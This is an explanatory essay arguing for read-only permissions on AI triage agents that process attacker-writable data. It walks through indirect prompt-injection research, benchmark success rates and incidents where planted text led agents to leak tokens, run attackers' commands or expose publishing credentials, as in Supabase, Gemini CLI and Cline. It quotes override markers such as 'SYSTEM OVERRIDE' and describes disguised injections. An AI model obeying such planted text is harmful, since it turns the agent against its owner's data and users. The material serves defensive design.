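# Least-privilege write restrictions for AI agents that read attacker-influenced data

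## Agents that read text attackers can write

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own steps to complete a task. Security teams now use agents to read descriptions of newly found software flaws, reports on attackers' methods, system logs and support tickets, which arrive faster than people can read them. Outsiders write much of this text, and some of them are attackers. If an attacker's text misleads the agent, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. A least-privilege write restriction removes the agent's permission to create, change or delete lasting data, except where its task requires it.

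In an invented example, with numbers chosen for later arithmetic, a triage agent works for an organisation with 20,000 machines and 3,000 open tickets, most of them requests that some team install a patch. Each day the agent reads 500 new vulnerability records, the published entries on software flaws, and ranks them by urgency. The real flow is somewhat lower. Most records carry a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported on 18 November that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000. That is about 310 a day, or 435 if all of them came out on weekdays.

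### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to software that checks its output for tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as a database query, that the software carries out. When the triage agent reaches a record of a flaw in a web server, the model outputs a request to search the inventory tool for the product and version. The software runs the search, finds, say, 140 machines, and adds that result to the model's existing text. The model then processes the whole text again and continues, perhaps by searching the open tickets or giving the flaw a place in the ranking.

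A language model receives the owner's standing instructions, the day's request, the outside record and the t results from its tools as a single sequence of text. Special markers show where each part starts, and developers train models to give the owner's part more weight than a tool's results. This training only makes the model more likely to follow the owner, and it can fail on wording it never covered. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers dealt with by sending commands separately from outsiders' values, so that no value could be run as a command. Current language models have no such separation between instructions and data.

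At first, attackers typed text into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker need not be the person typing. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for text that someone plants in data a model is likely to retrieve, so that the model treats it as an instruction. One of their targets was Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the web page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page worked even when the user could not see them. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They also described a variant in which a small injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which suits vulnerability records well because these are short and full of links.

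Three years later, such text was appearing on ordinary web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) described scans by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Some of the instructions they found were harmless, such as a request that the agent tweet like a bird. Other pages contained instructions to leak access keys or delete the user's files, and one included a complete PayPal transaction for any agent that could make payments. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google's scan covered blogs, forums and comment sections, so it doesn't measure how common such instructions are in vulnerability databases.

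### Who words a vulnerability record

Suppose a stranger finds a flaw in a small image-processing library and reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE programme has authorised to issue CVE numbers. Many software vendors are the authority for their own products, and GitHub is the authority for open-source projects that ask it to be. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme, handles cases no other authority covers, and its request form invites the reporter to suggest wording for the description. The authority considers the claim, assigns a number and publishes the record. Databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copy the record, and the triage agent gets it from one of them.

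The reporter's words can survive the whole trip, though some fields leave more room for them than others.

| Field | Who settles it | Room for an outsider's words |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | Numbering authority | None |
| Description | Numbering authority, often from the reporter's draft | Large: several sentences of free text |
| Affected product and versions | Numbering authority, from the vendor or reporter | Some: whoever publishes a package picks its name |
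| Reference links | Numbering authority, often from the reporter | Large: the page behind a link can change after publication |
| Credit | Numbering authority, from the name the reporter gives | A short line |
| Severity score | Usually the numbering authority | None for sentences, though the value can be wrong |

Staff at a numbering authority read draft advisories and would probably remove a sentence that told AI systems to ignore their instructions. They would have less reason to remove one that reads like ordinary repair advice. An attacker who maintains a package can also write its advisory, and so appear to be an expert.

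A second institution, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used to look at the record afterwards. NIST hosts the NVD and aimed to "enrich" every entry with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. It gave up that aim on 15 April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are already known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). Other records still enter the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The same output in 2026 would cover about two in five of the first 100,000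 records.

Two smaller changes in the same announcement are more relevant to planted text. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the numbering authority has supplied one. About a month later, a report by the US Commerce Department's inspector general called that scoring largely unnecessary, since nearly 80% of submissions already came with a score, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The description and the score now often come from the same party, typically a software vendor or MITRE, as ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* noted, so an agent learns little by checking one against the other. NIST also used to re-analyse every record that changed after enrichment. It now does so only when it knows of a change that materially affects its own additions,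 so someone can add new sentences to a description without NIST reviewing them.

Enrichment never screened for planted text, so its loss should not be overstated. Analysts added scores and product lists but did not check how the description might affect a language model. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had set out a framework for better CVE data in September. Better data would help the triage agent rank vulnerabilities correctly, but the description would still be free text written by someone outside the organisation.

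Vendor advisories can contain outside text even though the vendor's own staff write them, because they often repeat a researcher's account of the flaw and link to the researcher's site. Threat feeds, which are regularly updated streams of reports or indicators about attackers and their methods, are more open. Some free feeds accept submissions from anyone with an account. Even a feed written entirely by professionals quotes text that attackers chose, such as domain names, file names, phishing e-mails and ransom notes. Logs are more exposed still, because anyone who can send a request to a server can put text in its log.

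### How often planted text gets through

Text that attackers can write would matter much less if models reliably ignored instructions planted in it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested twelve published defences. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The paper argues that those evaluations used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automatic ones, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adapts. Its own automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored each one against the defended model, and kept and revised the best. They used reinforcement learning, a gradient method or a genetic search, depending on the defence. In an online competition, more than 500 people also tried to find successful attacks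 by hand.

Two of the twelve defences mainly concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten address planted text, and the adaptive attacks broke nearly all of them.

| Approach | Defences | Attackers' success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Mark off trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
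| Train the model on sample attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign | StruQ: every case; MetaSecAlign: 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Have a separate detector flag suspect text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Run a hidden check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel: every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

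The human attackers did even better than the automatic search. On the subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared them, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

The successful attack texts were often mundane. One that passed the Protect AI detector was a note stating that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file, and giving the file's number. Nothing in it looks like an attack, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate notes. A numbering authority's staff face roughly the same problem when they read a plausible paragraph of repair advice.

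These percentages may not apply directly to the triage agent. The attackers had ample computing power, and in the automatic attacks they got a score back after each try, whereas someone who plants a sentence in a CVE record does not see how a stranger's agent reacts to it. But that person can narrow the gap by buying access to the same commercial model, guessing at the tools around it, and rehearsing. The paper also warns that the percentages are not comparable across defences, since each defence was tested on its own benchmark. The study still shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts.

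Models have since become much better at resisting prompt injection, partly through exposure to attacks that adapt during training. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) described how OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, and a set of defending models against each other. GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of unfamiliar indirect-injection scenarios. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections.

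GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published on 24 July, includes results from a benchmark of indirect injection by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the same comparison, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that the benchmark used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and that a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% and 20.0% are not directly comparable, because the first is for single attempts at direct injection and the second is for up to 15 attempts at indirect injection. Still, the gap is a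 reason to be cautious about any single figure that a developer reports from its own attacks.

Much of the recent gain comes from software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes the figure in its title from the May card for Opus 4.8, which reported that rate per attempt for a browser agent with no extra protection. With safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5%. For Opus 5, the rate was 3.7% without safeguards, and no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios with them. The Space Lab describes the safeguards as probes on whatever the model reads, plus a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with it at 95% confidence,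 and attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

Repeated attempts can also make an attack more likely to succeed. The February system card for Opus 4.6 reported success rates by number of attempts, and VentureBeat highlighted the extremes. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The setting can therefore matter as much as the model, so a rate for coding or browsing can't be assumed to apply to vulnerability triage.

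The choice of model also greatly affects how often prompt injection succeeds. Late in 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own results for many developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that testers' success rate within 15 prompt injection attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Security teams have good reason to want such models, since their inventory and tickets then stay in-house, but open-weight models were generally more vulnerable in these tests.

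For the triage agent, 15 attempts means 15 records, or 3% of one day's intake. The attacker does not need to target one victim, because a public record goes to every organisation that subscribes to the database. Planting a record takes no more work if a thousand agents read it than if one does. An attacker can also test wordings beforehand and publish only one that works. An average success rate of 2% therefore offers little protection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025, as The Decoder recalled, that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. A designer can reasonably pick the most resistant model available and switch on every safeguard, but should still plan for some planted text to get through.

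### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security has long had to plan for components that sometimes fail. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the standard answer, least privilege, as one of eight design principles. It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage an accident or error can cause, though it does not make failure rarer, and it leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the principle to the military rule of need-to-know.

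Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the failure most relevant to agents. A company offered its customers a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and when one customer gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills with debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the system limited that permission to recording usage statistics.

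An agent that reads strangers' text is a deputy of this sort. Its owner grants the permissions, but whoever writes a vulnerability record supplies some of the text that influences how the agent uses them. The agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler in one respect. The compiler's customer could interfere only through the file name it asked for, whereas an agent may act on a request in any sentence it reads. Hardy's remedy was to make each caller supply the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would write to a customer's file only on that customer's authority. That works when a program can track which input came from whom, which a model that receives everything as one text cannot do reliably.

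It is safer for the deputy not to hold the permission at all, where the job allows it. The triage agent needs to read records, search the inventory and tickets, and produce a ranking. It would be convenient if the agent could also close tickets or correct inventory entries, but ranking requires neither. Each added permission would enlarge the agent's blast radius, which is everything an attacker could harm if they fully controlled the agent.

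## Why removing write access limits the damage

When the triage agent tries to close a ticket, its tool call reaches the ticket system with a credential, a digital key that identifies the agent's account. The ticket system checks that account's permissions, then carries out or refuses the request. Text planted in a vulnerability record can change which requests the model makes, but it can't change the permissions, which an administrator set earlier and the ticket system checks independently of the model. The ticket system therefore still refuses any request that the account isn't permitted to make.

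Removing write access limits the damage only if the check happens outside the model, every route to the data passes through it, and the agent cannot give itself more permissions. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids changes meets none of these conditions and removes none of the agent's real capabilities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts an agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, plus any service that will act on its behalf, as its real capabilities.

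Training a model to refuse planted instructions protects less reliably than removing write access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares such training with the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code. Programmers can rely on that feature because it works every time. Protection that blocked 99% of forbidden requests would still leave attackers free to search for the other 1%.

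Repeated attempts help that search, as they did against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that such a defence reduces the number of incidents but puts no upper limit on them.

Permissions are harder to settle in advance for an agent that takes any request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in a code repository and then to summarise it. The first request needs write access to a single comment box and the second needs none. The system therefore has to work out the right permissions from each request. The triage agent does the same job every day, so its owner can decide once that ranking requires no write access.

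### Telling an agent not to act

An owner who wants no changes could instruct the agent not to make any. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how well such an instruction works for agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults.

Shah wrote 42 test texts and placed them in five kinds of cloud data, including application logs, error reports and software build output. Ten were harmless controls, such as reports of resolved incidents. The other 32 contained planted commands, and six of those would have run an attacker's code on the machine. Some used crude markers such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", while others imitated repair advice and cited invented procedure numbers. The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test software recorded every command without running it.

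Eight models each faced every text five times under each of three prompts, for 160 attack trials per model and prompt. The "active" prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told it to execute fixes directly, but Shah reports results for this prompt only for the six code-running attacks and the harmless controls.

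| Model | Active: issued the planted command | Active: issued any dangerous command | Passive: issued the planted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
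| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The added instruction brought seven of the eight models below 2%, but Llama still issued the planted command in 48 of 160 trials. Zero failures in 160 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, and the passive column counts only exact copies of the planted command. Under the active prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the planted command, but in 31 trials it issued a dangerous command of its own after reading the text. It had recognised the injection in 115 of the 160 trials, so recognising an attack did not reliably keep the model from acting. Shah gives this broader count of dangerous commands only for the active prompt.

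The six code-running attacks show a similar pattern. Llama issued the command in 29 of 30 trials under the active prompt and 7 of 30 under the passive one. GPT-4o issued it in 22 trials under the active prompt, 28 under the encouraged one and none under the passive one. Neither Claude model issued such a command under any prompt. Even without an attacker, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of active trials on the harmless controls, apparently because it treated old repair notes as things to do. No model issued dangerous commands on these controls under the passive prompt.

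Shah wrote the attacks by hand and did not adapt them to each model, so a determined attacker might do better. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were already old when he ran the tests in April 2026, and newer models would probably resist more of these attacks. Either way, an instruction is only reliable if the model follows it every time.

In his list of mitigations, Shah asserts that an agent that can only read logs and describe resources cannot be exploited to gain privileges or run code, whatever text it reads. He did not test this, as no condition in LogJack removed the two command tools. The claim is nearly true by definition, because requesting a tool that does not exist has no effect, but it depends on the reading tools exposing nothing that gives access to other systems. *ESAA* (2026), a design for coding agents that denies them direct write access, likewise argues that this restriction reduces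 the harm a compromised agent can do.

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude on a code repository, where it may process text from strangers. The software kept secrets away from the agent's command tool, but Microsoft (2026) found that the file-reading tool could open a file containing an access key for Anthropic's service. An attacker who got the key out through some outbound channel could then use it without the agent. Anthropic blocked access to such files in May 2026.

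Narisetty and colleagues came closest to testing a read-only agent. They tested Progent, software that checks each tool call against fixed rules outside the model, with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Over three runs, Progent cut the attackers' average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that the researchers rewrote with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent restricts individual calls but can still permit writes that a task needs, so the experiment did not test a read-only agent. The researchers call their result one small-scale data point, and they did not test stronger, automatically optimised attacks.

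### Average damage and the worst day

Suppose the triage agent has permission to close tickets, and planted text manipulates it on 10% of days. On such a day, the attacker could have it close all 3,000 open tickets, so an average of 0.10 × 3,000 = 300 tickets are at risk per day. If better detection cuts the chance of manipulation to 1%, the average falls to 30, but the attacker could still have all 3,000 closed on a day when the manipulation succeeds.

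The average is a little misleading because most days have no false closures, while on a few days the attacker can cause as many as they want. If each day has a 1% chance of being one of those days, independently of the others, the owner has a 97% chance of at least one in a year. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the yearly chance is still about 31%.

An attacker who could close any of 3,000 tickets might close only the one about a flaw they plan to exploit, and hope that nobody looks for it. That would be more useful than closing all 3,000, which staff would notice within minutes and could probably reverse from the system's history. Detection makes it less likely that the attacker gets to choose a ticket, but doesn't reduce the number they can choose from.

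Without write access, the agent cannot close any tickets directly, even on the worst day. That limit does not depend on the 10% or the 1%, neither of which the owner can measure well. The owner can test the permission by trying to close a ticket with the agent's account, whereas testing a manipulation rate would require anticipating what attackers will write next year. An administrator can still set the permission wrongly, and a person could still close the wrong tickets after reading a misleading report, a danger that a later section discusses.

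### Writing to the data the agent reads

Letting the triage agent add notes to the organisation's local copy of the vulnerability records can be as dangerous as letting it close tickets, though it looks much milder. The owner might allow this so that the next day's run can reuse the notes, but the agent could then write to the same records it reads.

A manipulated agent could use write access to corrupt the records, for example by removing a vulnerable version from the list of affected products. Every later ranking would then be wrong without any further attack. The agent could also copy the attacker's instructions into its notes on other records. Those notes would remain after the database had withdrawn the original record, and the agent would read them again on each new run. Other agents and staff who use the local copy would read them too, and would have more reason to trust them because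 they would appear to come from the organisation's own agent. An attacker can exploit an agent's long-term memory in the same way, and Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack through ChatGPT's memory among their eleven real cases.

Microsoft found an attempt to use an AI agent to attack later readers of documentation, in a public copy of a large documentation project. The agent handled new issues, which are public requests and fault reports, and could search files, read them and propose changes. Someone filed an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature, and it led the agent to propose a documentation page with hidden code. The code would have run in visitors' browsers and sent away the tokens that kept them logged in. The page would have gone live only if a maintainer or an automatic process had accepted the proposal. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy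 to find out which attacks worked.

If an agent can write to a source that outsiders can read, an attacker can use that source to collect stolen data. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis, which used a connector that lets coding assistants query databases hosted on Supabase. An attacker submits a support ticket containing instructions to read a table of access tokens and add its contents to the same ticket as a new message. When a developer asks the assistant to list the latest tickets, it reads the instructions and follows them. The assistant can read the tokens because its credential bypasses the rules that normally limit which rows each user can see. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens in the reply.

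Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirmed that the attack could work in that set-up, but said no customer had reported such a leak. The company had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and found that this reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It also offered a read-only mode that blocks every query that would change the database, and its documentation now recommends that mode by default. Read-only mode would have stopped the attack at its last step, because the assistant could not have posted the tokens in the ticket. The assistant could still have read them, and Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in this mode, because the data might get out some other way.

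Agents that sort issues on software projects have had much the same problem. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes a test on a private copy of the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool. The agent held a token with write access to issues, as well as other credentials. A planted issue led it to replace that issue's text with the credentials, which anyone could have read if the repository had been public. The test exposed no real credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Daelman's employer, Aikido, sells tools that scan for such flaws, so its claim that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected deserves some caution. Aikido's first recommendation is to avoid giving these agents the ability to write to issues.

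### How far a write can reach

The agent's own permissions show only where the damage starts. Other software may act on what the agent writes, and that software often has wider permissions. To find the blast radius for changes, begin with the set of everything the agent can write. Then find each component that acts on anything in the set, and add everything that component can write. Repeat this until a round adds nothing new. In symbols, if W(c) is what component c can write, then

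B₀ = W(agent), and Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ together with W(c) for every component c that acts on something in Bₙ.

The process must end because an organisation has a finite number of things to write to. For the triage agent, suppose a scheduling program drops a machine from the night's patching when somebody closes that machine's ticket, and a deployment tool installs whatever the schedule lists.

| Round | Component | What it adds to the set |
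|---|---|---|
| Start | Triage agent with write access to tickets | 3,000 open tickets |
| 1 | Scheduling program, which acts on a ticket's status | The patching schedule |
| 2 | Deployment tool, which acts on the schedule | The software on 20,000 machines |
| 3 | None | Nothing, so the process stops |

The set shows where an effect can reach, but it overstates what an attacker could do there. For example, the scheduling program uses only a ticket's status, so a false closure can make a machine miss a patch but cannot put the attacker's software on it. An owner who needs more detail can list specific changes, such as "skip this patch", instead of whole systems. If the agent has no write access, the starting set is empty, and the whole set stays empty because other components have nothing written by the agent to act on.

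Other works define the set of resources at risk slightly differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents get permissions, describes an approach that counts every resource an agent can access in a graph of permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts only what one mistake can affect before a further step needs authorisation, so if approval were required between the tickets and the schedule, the set would end at the tickets. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which covers agents that pass tasks to other agents, gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 and each agent a ceiling, then proves that the possible damage cannot grow as a task moves down the chain. The proof assumes that each agent passes on no more permissions than it has. But the scheduling program got its permissions from an administrator, not from the triage agent, so a write to a ticket can affect things far beyond the triage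 agent's own permissions.

Checking requests one at a time can miss this growth. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes sequences in which every tool call follows the rules but the combined effect exceeds what the owner meant to allow.

A compromise in February 2026 shows how quickly the set of places an attacker can write to can expand. On 21 December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, had added an agent to sort new issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing an issue. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues. It could also run commands on its temporary machine, which gave it access to a cache of reusable files shared with the program that published Cline's nightly releases.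 An attacker could therefore get the agent to plant files in the cache, wait for the release program to load them, and take the credentials for publishing Cline. The set started with the issues and the cache, then grew to include Cline's published packages, and then the computers of everyone who installed them.

Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, got no useful reply, and made it public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). In his tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the planted request every time. Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but it deleted the wrong token when replacing its credentials. On 17 February somebody used the token it should have deleted to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent program. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000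 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

There is some doubt about how the intruder got the token. LWN's summary attributes the theft to a planted issue title. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache and thinks the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm it. According to the AI Incident Database, he also said he ran no tests on Cline's own repository. Rizwan treats the agent as the source of the flaw and promises that any future automation of this sort will be read-only and unable to run commands.

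### Biba's integrity rules

Computer scientists formalized this argument in the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted a shared computer that could hold military data. Most of the research concerned secrecy, but Kenneth Biba studied sabotage. His 1977 MITRE report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, separates direct threats, such as a malicious program overwriting a file, from indirect ones, in which a trusted program does harm because it uses data that a malicious program has altered. Biba compared the two to an assault with a knife and an assault with poisoned food. A planted sentence that leads an agent to close tickets is an indirect threat.

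Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, according to how much damage sabotaging it could cause. One of his policies, the low-water mark, lets a program's level fall as it works. L(p) is the level of a program and L(d) is the level of some data.

- When a program reads data, its new level is the lower of L(p) and L(d).
- A program may change data only if L(d) is no higher than L(p).
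- A program may call on another program only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

If strangers' text has level 0 and the organisation's tickets have level 1, the triage agent starts the day at level 1 and falls to 0 when it reads its first vulnerability record. From then on it may not change a ticket or call a level 1 scheduling program. It may still write a report if the report counts as level 0. Narisetty and colleagues apply the rules to agents in the same way, and point out that neither rule is enough alone, because lowering the agent's level only records the contamination, while restricting what it can do at that level blocks the harmful action.

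Biba also proved that the rules hold along a chain of programs. Suppose one program reads item 1 and writes item 2, another reads item 2 and writes item 3, and so on. After reading item 1, the first program's level is no higher than item 1's. It can write item 2 only if item 2's level is no higher than its own, so item 2's level is no higher than item 1's. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the last item's level can never be higher than the first's. Text from a stranger therefore cannot lead to a change in trusted data, however many programs handle it.

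The blast radius calculation follows these same chains, but it shows what happens when some programs break the rules that the theorem requires every program to obey. Under Biba's policy, a scheduling program that read a level 0 ticket would drop to level 0 and lose control of the machines. Real scheduling programs keep their permissions whatever they read, which is why a false closure can affect systems so far down the chain. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the idea to stored memories. Each memory keeps the authority of its original source and can gain more only when at least two independent parties support it.

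The low-water mark is awkward to use, as Biba admitted. A program can lose access to files it needs just by reading the wrong thing, and can recover only by being restarted. Biba's better-known strict policy keeps every level fixed and forbids a program to read data below its level or change data above it. Under that policy, a triage agent must run at level 0 from the start so that it can read the vulnerability records. A permanently read-only account achieves much the same for the tickets, without a permission disappearing halfway through a run. Either way, a needed change can reach the tickets only through a trusted check, which a later section describes how to build.

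Biba's rules deal only with changes to data. They let a level 0 agent read level 1 tickets, so they would not have kept Supabase's tokens secret if the assistant had another way to send the tokens out. The rules also protect only data that someone has assigned a level, and it is easy to forget to assign one to a shared cache like Cline's.

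## Finding everything the agent can change

Before changing any permission, the owner of the triage agent needs two lists. The first covers everything the agent reads and who can write each part of it. The second covers every write channel, meaning any route, intended or not, by which the agent can change lasting data or settings. The agent's account settings are only a starting point for the second list. For example, Cline's issue-sorting agent could change a shared cache that its GitHub permissions did not cover.

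### What the agent reads

The owner can mark each piece of text that reached the model in the full record of one day's run, and note who can choose its words. For the triage agent, the result might look like this.

| Source | Field | Who can choose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | Description, links, credit | The reporter or the numbering authority |
| Inventory | Product names and versions | Whoever publishes the package |
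| Inventory | Machine names | Whoever set up the machine |
| Tickets | Titles and comments | Any employee, and outsiders if e-mail can open a ticket |
| Tickets | Status | Staff and other programs, from a fixed set of values |
| The agent's saved notes | All | The agent, after reading any of the above |
| Tools | Descriptions and error messages | The tool's supplier |

Outsiders can write some of the text in the inventory and the tickets, even though both are internal to the organisation. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, describes an attack through a shop's customer database. A customer types instructions into a feedback or delivery field. When an employee later asks an agent to summarise that customer's purchases, the database returns the field with the purchase records, and the planted text makes the agent send colleagues a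 phishing e-mail.

The safest rule is to rate each source by its least trustworthy field. By that rule, every source in the table is open to outsiders, except perhaps the tickets, if only staff can create them and staff never paste in text from elsewhere. The owner can also have a tool leave out any field the task doesn't use, such as the credit line.

### What the agent can write to

For each write channel, the owner records what it can change, whether staff could undo the change, and whether ranking needs it.

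| Channel | What it can change | Can staff undo it? | Does ranking need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared tools for updating tickets and inventory | 3,000 tickets and the entries for 20,000 machines | The values, yes; a missed night of patching, no | No |
| General tools, such as a shell or free-form SQL | Anything their account can change | Only as far as backups and logs allow | No |
| Read requests with side effects | Caches, scan queues, "last viewed" marks, sometimes real data | Usually, if anyone notices | The reading, yes; the side effects, no |
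| Files and configuration | The agent's instructions, tool list and schedule; old rankings | Yes, if someone keeps earlier versions | One new ranking a day, which other software can save |
| Stored memory | What later runs take as known | The entry, yes; decisions based on it, often not | No |
| Credentials inherited from a user | Everything that user can change, including mail and code | Varies; nobody can recall a read e-mail | No |

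A shell accepts any command, so its row can't list particular changes. The owner has to look up what the account it runs under can do on each system, and do the same for any credentials the agent inherits. If an analyst starts the agent from their own login, the agent may be able to edit the patching schedule because the analyst can.

Configuration files deserve a separate check because editing them can expand what the agent can change in every other row. For example, an agent that can edit its own tool list could restore the ticket-closing tool its owner removed.

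Read requests are on the list because looking something up can leave a lasting change. Park describes a search system that stores a new entry whenever it finds no earlier match. An attacker's text can enter the store as one of these entries, and the system later returns it to users who search for something similar. Free-form SQL has a related problem because a SELECT query in the PostgreSQL database system normally only reads, but it can call a stored function that deletes rows.

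### Why tool labels are not enough

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. A supplier can label an MCP tool as read-only or destructive. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the software that runs an agent may approve read-only tools without asking the user, which makes a wrong label dangerous.

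Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that these labels are optional and nothing enforces them. They collected the labels of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26.0% had none. One publisher, which labels everything, supplied 45.0% of the tools. Without that publisher, 47.2% had no labels. They did not run any tools, so their figures describe only what publishers declare.

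Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code. Their detector, which asks a language model whether the two match, flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%). About a quarter of the flagged tools had undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. One tool was described as running SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database, but its code ran any SQL and saved the changes. Another was described as saving a file, but it also made the file executable.

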